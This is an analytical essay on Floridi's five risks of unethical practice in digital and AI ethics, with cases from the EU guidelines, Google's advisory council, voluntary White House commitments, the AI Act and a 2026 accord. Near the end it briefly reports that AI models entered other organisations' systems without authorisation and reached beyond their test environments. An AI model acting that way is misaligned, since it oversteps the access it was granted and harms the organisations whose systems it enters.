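# Floridi's five risks of being unethical in digital and AI ethics

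## The 2019 paper and the five malpractices it names

Floridi's five risks of being unethical are malpractices that can undermine efforts to put ethical principles into practice when designing and using digital technology, particularly AI. Floridi (2019) named them ethics shopping, ethics bluewashing, ethics lobbying, ethics dumping and ethics shirking in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, a nine-page editor's letter in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, then worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in London. According to a case study for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research, he also chaired AI4People, the first European project on socially good AI, and his work influenced how the European Commission and companies such as Microsoft deal with digital technology.

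Digital ethics studies the moral problems that arise from data, algorithms, AI and related practices. Floridi's *What is data ethics?* defines data ethics in much the same way, and counts programming, hacking and professional codes among the practices. Slides from Oxford University Innovation (2018) give examples of these problems, such as whether someone can re-identify a person in a dataset, who is responsible for what an algorithm does, and whether people consented to a second use of their data.

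Much of what companies do in this area is self-regulation, meaning that a company or industry writes its own rules and is responsible for enforcing them, though they may go unenforced. The main difference between a principle ("AI should be fair") and a binding rule is that a person harmed by a breach of a binding rule can go to a court or regulator. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, also pointed out that since AI ethics principles have no legal grounding, nothing stops a country or company from suddenly adopting a different set because it is more convenient or better for business.

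In 2019 there were many sets of principles to choose from. Floridi counted more than 70 recommendations on the ethics of AI alone, all from the previous two years. Morley and colleagues, including Floridi, gave the same figure that month, but for a three-year period. Companies and governments added to the number because they felt pressure to issue their own declarations and not look left behind.

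In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six prominent documents: the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration, the engineering association IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a House of Lords committee report, the tenets of the industry-backed Partnership on AI, and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). They found 47 principles in these documents and argued that five cover them all. Four are the standard principles of bioethics. Beneficence means that AI should promote well-being and dignity and sustain the planet. Non-maleficence means that it should do no harm, above all to privacy and security. Autonomy means that people keep the power to decide which decisions to hand to a machine, and can take them back. Justice covers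 shared benefits and the avoidance of unfair discrimination. Floridi and Cowls added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines an answer to "how does it work?" with an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?". The other four depend on it, since nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without some idea of what it is doing.

Floridi and Cowls found only three of their five principles in the IEEE document. They also warned that the six documents often use similar words with different meanings. For example, the documents caution against harm but leave it unclear whether the people who build AI or the technology itself should avoid causing it. All six came from global initiatives or from Western liberal democracies. The paper discloses that Facebook and Google both supported Floridi's work.

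Still, if the documents mostly agree, the question of *which* ethics loses some of its urgency. Floridi's letter is about the next question, how to apply ethics so that it makes a difference, and about what can go wrong on the way:

- Ethics shopping: picking or adapting ethical principles to justify what one already does.
- Ethics bluewashing: making misleading ethical claims, or taking superficial measures, to look more ethical than one is.
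- Ethics lobbying: using ethics to delay, weaken, replace or avoid good and necessary law.
- Ethics dumping: doing research elsewhere that would be unacceptable at home, and importing its results.
- Ethics shirking: doing less of one's ethical duty in a given context the lower one mistakenly thinks its return there to be.

Josh Cowls, Floridi's co-author on the five principles, called these malpractices the "ethics gerunds". He suggested that shopping, bluewashing and lobbying are more "distractive", and that dumping and shirking are more "destructive". Floridi doesn't explain the two terms, but presumably the distractive malpractices draw the attention of the public or legislators away from what a company does, while the destructive ones leave particular people worse off. Lobbying doesn't fit this grouping well, because Floridi thinks it can cause a great deal of damage by delaying a law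 that people need.

Floridi described the five as "more clusters than individual risks" and said there may be other clusters. He chose these because they had already appeared, or could be foreseen, in the international debate. He cited three examples: an assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, the closure of Google's AI ethics council, and the European Commission's new ethics guidelines. He disclosed that he had been a member of Google's council and still belonged to the group that wrote the guidelines.

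### Where the labels came from

Floridi adopted most of this vocabulary, and some of the terms changed meaning along the way. In March 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an advisory body to the European Commission, used "ethics shopping" to describe developers moving their work to regions with lower ethical standards, which it feared would happen if countries regulated AI unevenly. That is much closer to what Floridi calls dumping. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, picked up the phrase and applied it to choosing among competing ethical frameworks. Floridi uses it in that sense too, but it is unclear whether he got it from Wagner, because his letter cites neither text. For the image of a market in principles, he cites an article he wrote with the British politician Lord Clement-Jones.

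Bluewashing is the digital ethics version of greenwashing. The word "greenwashing" dates from the 1980s, according to *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), and refers to environmental claims that mask less desirable practices. Floridi chose blue because digital ethics had no colour of its own. In a footnote, he distinguishes his term from an older "bluewashing", a critical term for companies' use of partnerships with the United Nations to improve their reputations. Many other writers prefer "ethics washing", which Wagner credits to a talk by Chris Marsden in Cambridge in May 2018. That term usually has a broader meaning. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), it means adopting the language of ethics both to reduce public scrutiny and to avoid regulation, so it includes lobbying as well.

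The term "ethics dumping" comes from a European Commission call for projects of around two million euros, *Reducing the risk of exporting non ethical practices to third countries*, which used it for the export of research practices that Europe would not accept on ethical grounds. Floridi dates the term to 2013, while Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Dumping*, date it to 2014. Both dates are defensible, because the call belongs to the 2014 round but is listed in the European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2014–2015* (2013), which is dated 10 December 2013. The Commission's definition covers only the export of these practices, and Floridi extended it to include the import of the results.

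The term "shirking" comes from finance, by way of an unpublished paper by Cowls, Marie-Thérèse Png and Yung Au. When N workers share a reward equally, each gets only 1/N of what their own extra effort earns, and so has a reason to slack. Freeman, Kruse and Blasi (2010), in *Shared Capitalism at Work*, call this the free rider or 1/N problem. These workers are right that their return is low, whereas Floridi's definition of shirking requires that the low return be a *mistaken* perception. For lobbying, Floridi used the existing word.

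### One company, five malpractices

A hypothetical company in the EU sells face-recognition software to shops and police forces. For years it has stored the face of everyone who walks past its cameras, without their consent. When ethics codes become fashionable, its managers read a dozen and adopt one that covers accuracy in detail but leaves out consent. Even if the company follows this code exactly and tells no lies, it is ethics shopping, because it chose the standard to fit what it was already doing.

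Next it advertises the software as free of racial bias, although its engineers have never compared error rates between groups. It also appoints an ethics board that meets once a year and cannot stop a sale. Both actions are bluewashing, because they are meant to make customers believe it has done ethical work that it hasn't.

Parliament then considers a bill that would require the police to get a judge's permission before scanning a crowd. The company sends legislators its code and the names on its board, and argues that these safeguards would make a law redundant. If the bill is good and necessary, this is lobbying, even if everything the company tells them is true. The company has now used the same code for three purposes, which helps explain why Floridi speaks of clusters.

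Floridi illustrates dumping with face recognition. An EU company trains its algorithm on the personal data of people in a non-EU country with weaker data protection, which it could not lawfully do at home under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It then brings the finished algorithm back and sells it without penalty.

Shirking can happen without any research being moved. Suppose the company sells the same product in a rich country and a poor one. In the rich country it tests for errors, trains the police officers who use the system and answers people it has wrongly identified. It has the same duties in the poor country but does less there, because its managers assume that this work earns them nothing and that complaints are the local reseller's responsibility.

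### Is malpractice a mistake?

Floridi ends with a hopeful idea that he calls Socratic. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates holds that nobody does wrong willingly, because people who choose badly have mistaken something bad for something good. Floridi makes the milder claim that malpractice is often the result of a misjudged solution or a mistaken opportunity. A company takes a shortcut or postpones a problem, believing this will deal with it, but the problem grows and gets harder to solve the longer it waits. If the company understood this early enough, it would have less reason to take the shortcut. "Not knowing better is the source of a lot of evil", Floridi writes, so the solution is often more and better information for all.

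But a firm may know exactly what it is doing. Floridi says firms bluewash to distract people from what is going wrong, avoid changing their behaviour, save money, and gain an advantage such as goodwill. He adds that these goals are compatible, and that bluewashing often costs a fraction of what the real work would. A manager who wants all four and achieves them has not obviously misjudged anything.

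One reply, which has some merit, is that the manager has misjudged the long run. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* lists consumer backlash, regulatory penalties and loss of trust among the long-term risks of greenwashing, against short-term gains in money or reputation. But these risks may never materialize, or may do so only after the person who gained has changed jobs. Floridi himself does not rely on the long run when he discusses lobbying. He mentions the argument that lobbying is short-sighted because legislation catches up sooner or later, but says that, whether or not this argument is convincing, the tactic can do much harm in the meantime.

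There is also direct evidence that some people in the industry are not confused. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* quotes an ethnographer of Silicon Valley who routinely heard ethics presented, at ethics events and workshops, as the self-regulation that would keep government regulation away. Mökander and Axente (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, warn from experience in other sectors that companies may withhold inside knowledge from regulators and use that advantage to obtain weaker standards.

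Ignorance explains some real cases of ethics dumping better than others. Schroeder and colleagues examined 28 cases and sorted the underlying attitudes and conduct into six categories, including lack of due diligence and double standards. Some of the researchers plainly needed to know more. A US university set out to engineer a banana rich in beta-carotene for Uganda, where farmers already grew unmodified varieties that contained more of it than the new one would. Ignorance explains much less of a 1995 case in which a US university team took blood samples from tens of thousands of poor Chinese villagers. The samples helped bring a drug company investments worth millions of dollars, while the donors each got a meal and at most three dollars.

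So it matters who receives the information. In the Socratic argument, the wrongdoer receives it and then sees the error. But customers, journalists and regulators can also receive it, which makes malpractice riskier regardless of what the wrongdoer knew. Most of Floridi's practical proposals against bluewashing, such as transparency and certification, seem to work at least partly in this second way, which makes them stronger.

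Floridi says that better understanding will not eliminate the five malpractices but will reduce them "insofar as they are genuinely based on misunderstanding and misjudgements". That is hard to dispute, but he does not estimate how far they are. Shirking is the only one of the five that involves a mistake by definition. But a firm that *correctly* concluded that decent conduct in some poor country would not benefit it would escape the label and behave in the same way.

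### How others have used the list

Later authors have tended to use only some of the five risks. Morley and colleagues used three in their review of tools to help developers apply ethics. They thought that growing agreement on principles might lessen shopping, but that bluewashing and shirking would remain as long as developers lacked practical guidance. Mökander and Axente used shopping, bluewashing and lobbying to test their own proposal, in which auditors check an organisation's automated systems against stated ethical principles. They conceded that the proposal is vulnerable to all three. They argued that publishing the principles may counteract shopping, and that an independent audit with public results can reduce bluewashing. They had no comparable answer for lobbying, and treated self-governance as valuable only so far as someone can curb that risk.

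*Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021), on AI in financial technology, adopts all five risks and Floridi's remedies. Floridi reused the material in the fifth chapter of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), "From Principles to Practices: the Risks of being Unethical". Writers who adopt only some of the five most often leave out dumping. Neither Morley and colleagues nor Mökander and Axente included it, although Floridi had predicted that it would become increasingly serious.

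## Ethics shopping and bluewashing in the EU guidelines and Google's advisory council

An organization is ethics shopping when it chooses principles to fit what it already does, and so never measures its conduct against a public standard. A hospital that reads ten codes and adopts the strictest isn't shopping if it intends to change its conduct to comply.

Floridi thinks that each new set of principles enlarges a "market of principles and values", where an organisation can look for the ethics that best suits its current behaviour. If two AI companies follow different codes, a customer can't easily tell whether they accept the same principles, let alone which one behaves better. As a result, competition and public criticism put little pressure on the worse one.

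Floridi himself raises the objection that, since he and Cowls found that prominent documents mostly agree, the principles on offer may differ mainly in wording. He concedes that this is true of much of the variety, but replies that loose wording is itself a problem because it lets readers interpret a principle to suit themselves. For example, two lenders might both promise that their software is "fair", one meaning that it applies the same rule to every applicant and the other that it turns away good borrowers at the same rate in every ethnic group. Each lender could then keep its promise as it understands it while failing the other's test.

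That reply seems right, but it also makes ethics shopping harder to stop. Replacing seventy documents with one would not help much if that one were loosely worded.

### The EU guidelines as a cure

Floridi's remedy for ethics shopping is a clear, shared and publicly accepted standard. He called the new HLEG guidelines the closest thing in the EU to a comprehensive, authoritative and public standard for socially good AI. Anyone in the EU could now subscribe to them, so a company that kept shopping for principles would at least be easier to notice.

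The European Commission set up the expert group in June 2018. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and published the final version on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are voluntary. They begin with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. These are close to Floridi and Cowls's five principles without beneficence, which Smuha names as one of the points the group disputed most. The group derived seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability, from its principles and turned each requirement into questions that a developer can ask about a particular system. It wanted to test these questions on real cases before publishing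 them, but its nine-month deadline left no time.

So the group did try to tighten the wording. In *No red lines*, a critical report on how the group worked, Klöver and Fanta found the guidelines remarkably concrete compared with earlier voluntary codes. They objected to what had been removed from the text and who had removed it.

Of the 52 experts, 23 came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobby associations, industry had 26 seats, half the group. There were four experts in ethics, and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, a member of the group, thought industry dominated it too much. The software company SAP, for example, had an employee in the group, belonged to a lobby association with a seat, and had the group's chairman on its supervisory board.

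Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the four ethicists. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines", and it does not appear in the final version. Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, had made sure of this. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

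In a newspaper article quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject. He thought "trustworthy AI" was nonsense, since only people can be trustworthy, and that the phrase served to decorate an investment strategy. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes a more generous passage, in which Metzinger praises the document's grounding in European fundamental values and finds its abstract principles at least acceptable. He wrote that the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

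These opinions don't contradict each other, since the best document available can still be weak. But Metzinger used "ethics washing" to mean that companies prolong an ethical debate to postpone or prevent legislation. Floridi would call this lobbying, and the evidence for it here is modest. The group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late, and Klöver and Fanta thought this suited Digitaleurope well. By late June 2019, however, the group had published recommendations that called for exploring binding rules.

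Smuha also gives reasons to doubt that industry got everything it wanted. Metzinger complained that no non-negotiable principles remained, but the final text describes certain fundamental rights as absolute, with human dignity as the example. It also says that developers should not go ahead with a system if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger's complaint is therefore too strong, but he still has a point, because covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons survive in the guidelines only as "critical concerns" to consider carefully. It is also much harder to establish that a system offends against human dignity than that a government is scoring its citizens.

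### The dispute over long-term risks

The group also cut a section on the possibility that AI systems might one day become independent of people, or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger thought this was very unlikely but should not be ignored. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in the document. Only a footnote remained, stating that some members saw such long-term risks and many others thought them unrealistic.

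Smuha's account is the closest thing to a defence of Floridi and Dignum, though it does not name them. The group argued about these scenarios until the last hour of its last meeting. Most members accepted that long-term risks matter but disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence (a machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can) was one of them. Smuha adds that on the most controversial points, members often did not split between industry and everyone else. This fits the report of the threat, since Floridi and Dignum were both academics. The section's removal is therefore poor evidence that companies controlled the text.

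Smuha argues that the consensus rule stopped any group of members from imposing its views on the others. Any member, including Metzinger, could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but none did. But a consensus rule protects members much better against unwanted additions than against deletions. If everyone has to accept a passage for it to stay, a determined minority can get it removed, which may be how the red lines and the long-term risks were cut.

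It is unclear whether a shared standard can stop ethics shopping if the companies that should follow it helped to write it. But there is a good practical reason to include them. The guidelines are voluntary, and a strict document that no company adopts would achieve little. A mild standard also makes it easier for outsiders to compare companies, because they all answer the same questions.

It does less to prevent self-serving justification. If companies can remove a standard's restrictions on what they already do or hope to do, they have collectively fitted the code to their conduct. This falls outside Floridi's definition of ethics shopping, since nobody picks from a variety of offers, but it may be worse because the finished document carries the European Commission's authority. The deletion of the red lines looks somewhat like this, although Klöver and Fanta don't connect it to any particular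 product. The guidelines also contain a section on trade-offs, which the group added because commenters wanted help with conflicts between principles. That section leaves companies to do much of the weighing themselves, which brings back some of the freedom of interpretation that worried Floridi.

### What counts as bluewashing

Bluewashing also depends on purpose, which is to look more ethical than one is. Floridi includes ethical claims that are merely unsubstantiated as well as those that are misleading. The audience is usually the public but may be a company's own shareholders, and the company may want to distract them from something it should be doing but isn't.

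Bluewashing combines easily with ethics shopping. A company picks principles that already fit its practices, publicises them as widely as it can, and then presents its technology as ethical without improving it. The company may really follow the principles, but it misleads people by giving the impression that doing so took effort. Floridi thinks greenwashers find this combination harder, presumably because environmental standards are more settled. He argues that bluewashing is especially tempting in AI because there are many ethical problems, solving them may be expensive, and people are often unsure what the right norms are.

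Floridi's examples of superficial measures include sponsorship and setting up advisory groups "that may be powerless or insufficiently critical". Seven weeks before he published this, Google closed an advisory group he belonged to.

### Google's advisory council

Google had adopted a set of AI principles in June 2018. On 26 March 2019 Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced on Google's behalf that eight outsiders would advise it on hard questions arising under those principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Besides Floridi, they were:

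- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- De Kai, a researcher in language processing
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics
- William Burns, a former US diplomat
- Dyan Gibbens, head of a company that builds autonomous systems for the defence industry
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank

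The council, ATEAC for short, was to meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying the council was not the right forum for him. On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter demanding the removal of James, whose views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). By that evening 855 employees and 143 other people had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Nearly 2,500 employees eventually signed. Gibbens was controversial too, because thousands of staff had earlier protested against Google's supply of AI for military drone imaging.

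Floridi sided with the protesters about James but stayed on the council. In a public statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee*, he called inviting her "a grave error" and said he had recommended that Google remove her. According to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019), he had not known in advance who the other members would be. He thought the council was a good idea and wanted to argue with James from inside it, and he was not convinced that "resigning before even trying" was the best course. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google closed it before it had met, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

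Floridi doesn't say in his letter whether the case illustrates bluewashing or any of the other four malpractices, but his word "powerless" fits the council. Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness, one of a dozen experts in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, said such a group needs the authority to say no to projects, and ATEAC had none. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of research or product development. The council would also have worked from principles Google had written for itself. The philosopher Evan Selinger said that people in universities, civil society and technology companies had consistently told him these principles were flexible enough that Google would not have to sacrifice long-term growth.

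The description "insufficiently critical" does not fit Google's advisory council well. Within a week of the announcement, one member had left and another had publicly accused Google of a serious ethical mistake. Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, writes that Google told her it wanted people who would say exactly what they thought. The members were to spend a day, at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from them, on a "stress test" of its draft policy on face recognition. Bryson accepts that the council was never meant to control Google. In her view it was not an ethics board, and it was useful because it brought in people the company would never employ.

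Google also does not seem to have made a clearly misleading claim. Walker promised "diverse perspectives to inform our work" in the announcement, which is about what such a council could provide. But Google did not publish its reasons for choosing these eight people, so outsiders had little to judge it by.

Google's purpose in creating the council is the hardest part to establish. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have included James and Gibbens to appease its right-wing critics, since its chief executive was meeting President Trump at about the same time. If so, Google wanted to look politically balanced more than it wanted to look ethical. The planned day on face recognition is some evidence that Google sincerely wanted advice, though the account comes from a member who regretted the closure. But Google gave up the whole council when one appointment became embarrassing, which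 suggests that it could manage without the advice. ATEAC was a weak measure, but this evidence is not enough to show that Google created it to mislead.

Boing Boing published a suggestion that a better board would make specific recommendations in public, and Google would then say whether it had followed them and why. Such a board could be just as powerless as Google's council, but anyone could see when the company ignored it.

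### Measuring promises against disclosures

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for published evidence that companies had kept their promises. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, reporting publicly on what models can and can't do, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept these commitments.

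Wang and colleagues broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator, counting only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was about 53%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero and none getting full marks.

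A zero means only that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, so a low score doesn't prove bluewashing. A company may have done the work without disclosing it. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting included a promise to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights. Some commitments also suited some signatories poorly, such as those that mostly don't develop models. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

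The same caution applies to high scores. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the 16 don't make models that produce either.

Some companies' statements about themselves are better evidence of bluewashing. Meta claimed to have met its commitment to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting, not information sharing. Salesforce took credit for a scheme that rewards outsiders who find security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Both claims come close to the "unsubstantiated claims" in Floridi's definition. It is unclear whether either company meant to look better than it was or just interpreted a vague commitment generously.

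### Transparency and certification

Floridi's remedies for bluewashing would make that question matter less. He asks companies to publish evidence for their ethical claims. He also wants the public and the members of executive boards and advisory councils to be better educated about which practices work. Wang and colleagues reach similar conclusions from their scores. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show success, and that companies report what they have done, for example six months after signing. They commend Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments to the actions it has taken. Critics can use the page to find actions to examine, though it doesn't prove that those actions are enough.

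Floridi also proposes measures of trustworthiness that would let customers compare products and, in the longer term, a system of certification. A certificate would spare customers from checking the evidence themselves, and he hopes it would make bluewashing "as visible and shameful as greenwashing". Certification would work only if ethics shopping were solved too, because if certifiers can choose among many standards, companies can shop for a certificate as they now shop for a code. A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it examines also has a reason to be lenient.

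Even an honest certifier needs a standard precise enough for a company to fail. One of the White House commitments was to protect children, but it did not specify what that required, so Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations. They did this although they noted that the end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A certifier working from the same wording would have had little ground to refuse Meta.

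## Ethics lobbying and the White House accord of 2026

Floridi defines ethics lobbying as exploiting ethics to hold back or weaken "good and necessary legislation" or its enforcement. A company does this when it uses its own ethics code to argue that a good safety rule is unnecessary, whereas telling legislators that the rule would cost too much is ordinary lobbying. Floridi thinks ethics lobbying is more likely in the digital sector than elsewhere, because digital companies can present ethics as an alternative to law in the name of innovation and economic growth. A chemical company would find it much harder to argue that a voluntary code should replace legal limits on river pollution.

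Ethics lobbying can do harm beyond delaying legislation. Until a new law passes, it can let companies avoid the more demanding readings of existing law, complying with its letter but not its spirit. Legislators may also pass a law that suits the lobbyist better than the one they would otherwise have passed, and a weak law can stay in force for decades.

Floridi warns that the mere suspicion of lobbying can undermine the value of all ethical self-regulation. Even a company with a strict code and no hidden motive then gets little credit for its code, so it has less reason to have one.

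### Soft ethics

Floridi regrets this because he thinks self-regulation can complement the law, though not replace it. Where no law exists, as with experiments in augmented reality when he was writing, a company's own rules may be the only ones. Where a law is unclear, ethics can help interpret it, for example by clarifying what the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions means. Where the law is clear, a company can still choose not to do something legal, such as automating a medical procedure with no human supervision, or choose to do something the law doesn't require, such as improving conditions for gig workers.

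Floridi uses the term "soft ethics" for doing more than a morally acceptable law requires, and one of his examples is paying employees more than the legal minimum. Soft ethics assumes that a company already obeys the law, so it can't replace legal compliance. But a company could lobby to keep the legal minimum low and then take credit for exceeding it.

Floridi's remedy for ethics lobbying is good, well-enforced legislation together with public exposure. Relying on legislation is somewhat circular, because successful lobbying prevents good laws. Floridi accepts that such laws are easier to achieve when lobbyists have less influence over lawmakers or when public opinion presses lawmakers to act. He hopes the industry will help expose ethics lobbying through a sector-wide code, since companies generally benefit when people can trust voluntary rules. However, companies may also all benefit when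 one of them gets a costly law delayed, so they seem doubtful candidates to expose the lobbying behind it.

### Should industry write the rules?

Wagner was more suspicious than Floridi of the whole turn to ethics. In his 2018 essay he argued that governments that cannot or will not regulate technology choose ethics as the easy option, so that ethics becomes the new industry self-regulation. He did not conclude that companies should give up on ethics. He proposed six criteria for a serious ethical commitment:

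- Outsiders with a stake in the matter take part early and regularly.
- Someone external and independent has oversight, though not necessarily in public.
- The procedures for making decisions are transparent, including the reasons.
- The standards are stable and not arbitrary, and their authors can justify the choice of values.
- Ethics does not substitute for fundamental or human rights.
- The commitment explains how it relates to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

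Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, was more concerned with who pays for research. In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), he pointed to Facebook's 7.5 million dollars for an AI ethics centre in Munich and a US government programme on fairness in AI that Amazon co-funded. Benkler thought companies' input was essential, but they should not have the power to frame research into how their systems affect society. He wanted public money for independent research and an obligation on companies to share data. Research funding matters for lobbying because legislators rely on experts to tell them which laws are good and necessary. Floridi, whose own work Facebook and Google have supported, cites Benkler when he says the digital sector is especially prone to ethics lobbying.

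The legal scholar Elettra Bietti argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that such attacks could go too far. She thought some critics had come to treat ethics as nothing but boards, codes and public relations, and so trivialised moral philosophy along with its misuse. She sees ethics as a way of inquiring into which policies are better, including whether to legislate. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects ethics altogether, but it does little to answer Wagner and Benkler, who mainly object to companies controlling it. It also shows why Floridi's definition needs moral philosophy, since nobody can identify ethics lobbying without first deciding whether a law is good.

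### Floridi's verdict in 2021

Two and a half years after naming the five risks, Floridi (2021) wrote in *The End of an Era* that self-regulation "did not work" and that law should replace it as soon as possible. He recalled meetings in Brussels after 2004 at which managers, legislators and civil servants all favoured self-regulation. Facebook proposed codes of conduct that would supposedly keep children under 13 off its platform. Floridi objected at the time that giving parents more power should not shift legal responsibility onto them. If a child buys alcohol in an English shop, he wrote, the parents may be reprimanded, but the shop is in legal trouble.

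Floridi served on an earlier Google council, which advised on the "right to be forgotten" from 2014, and thought it had some success. He found most of what followed disappointing, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data and ATEAC, which he now called "blatantly ill-conceived". He also thought the hundreds of AI codes showed how empty self-regulation had become. He blamed the failure on top managers, who seemed unwilling or unable to change deeply rooted behaviour.

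Floridi had already said in 2019 that self-regulation could not replace the law, so this was less of a reversal than it sounds. He had changed his estimate of how companies would respond if society invited them to regulate themselves. He still thought the attempt had been reasonable, and he credited the expert group behind the HLEG guidelines with providing the ethical framework for the EU's AI Act. He also kept a role for soft ethics where the law is absent, ambiguous, or clear and sound. That is a large exception, because companies that regulate themselves where the law is absent are doing what he had just declared a failure.

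### What became of the AI Act

Floridi expected law to take over in the EU, and it partly has. The AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and cover some kinds of social scoring, one of the red lines Metzinger wanted. Companies that violate these prohibitions can be fined. The Act exempts military uses, so it does not cover autonomous weapons, which were also on Metzinger's list.

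Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that make general-purpose models to document them, and those with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Most duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, so the proposal alone does not show that lobbying worked.

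Better evidence of lobbying dates from before the Act passed. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), Billy Perrigo of Time magazine reported on a paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in 2022. The company argued that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and described the safeguards it had adopted against misuse. This comes close to ethics lobbying, because OpenAI was using voluntary measures to support its case for lighter legal duties. But OpenAI could reply that the law should not treat a model as high-risk when most of its uses are harmless. The final Act gives general-purpose models separate duties, which suggests that legislators saw some merit in distinguishing a model from its uses, or that the lobbying succeeded.

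### The accord of September 2026

The US federal government has moved towards self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

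The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that they accepted for frontier models, the most advanced ones:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
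- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The clause on hacking followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

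The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Congress was also unlikely to pass anything stronger. Duball reports that Trump opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

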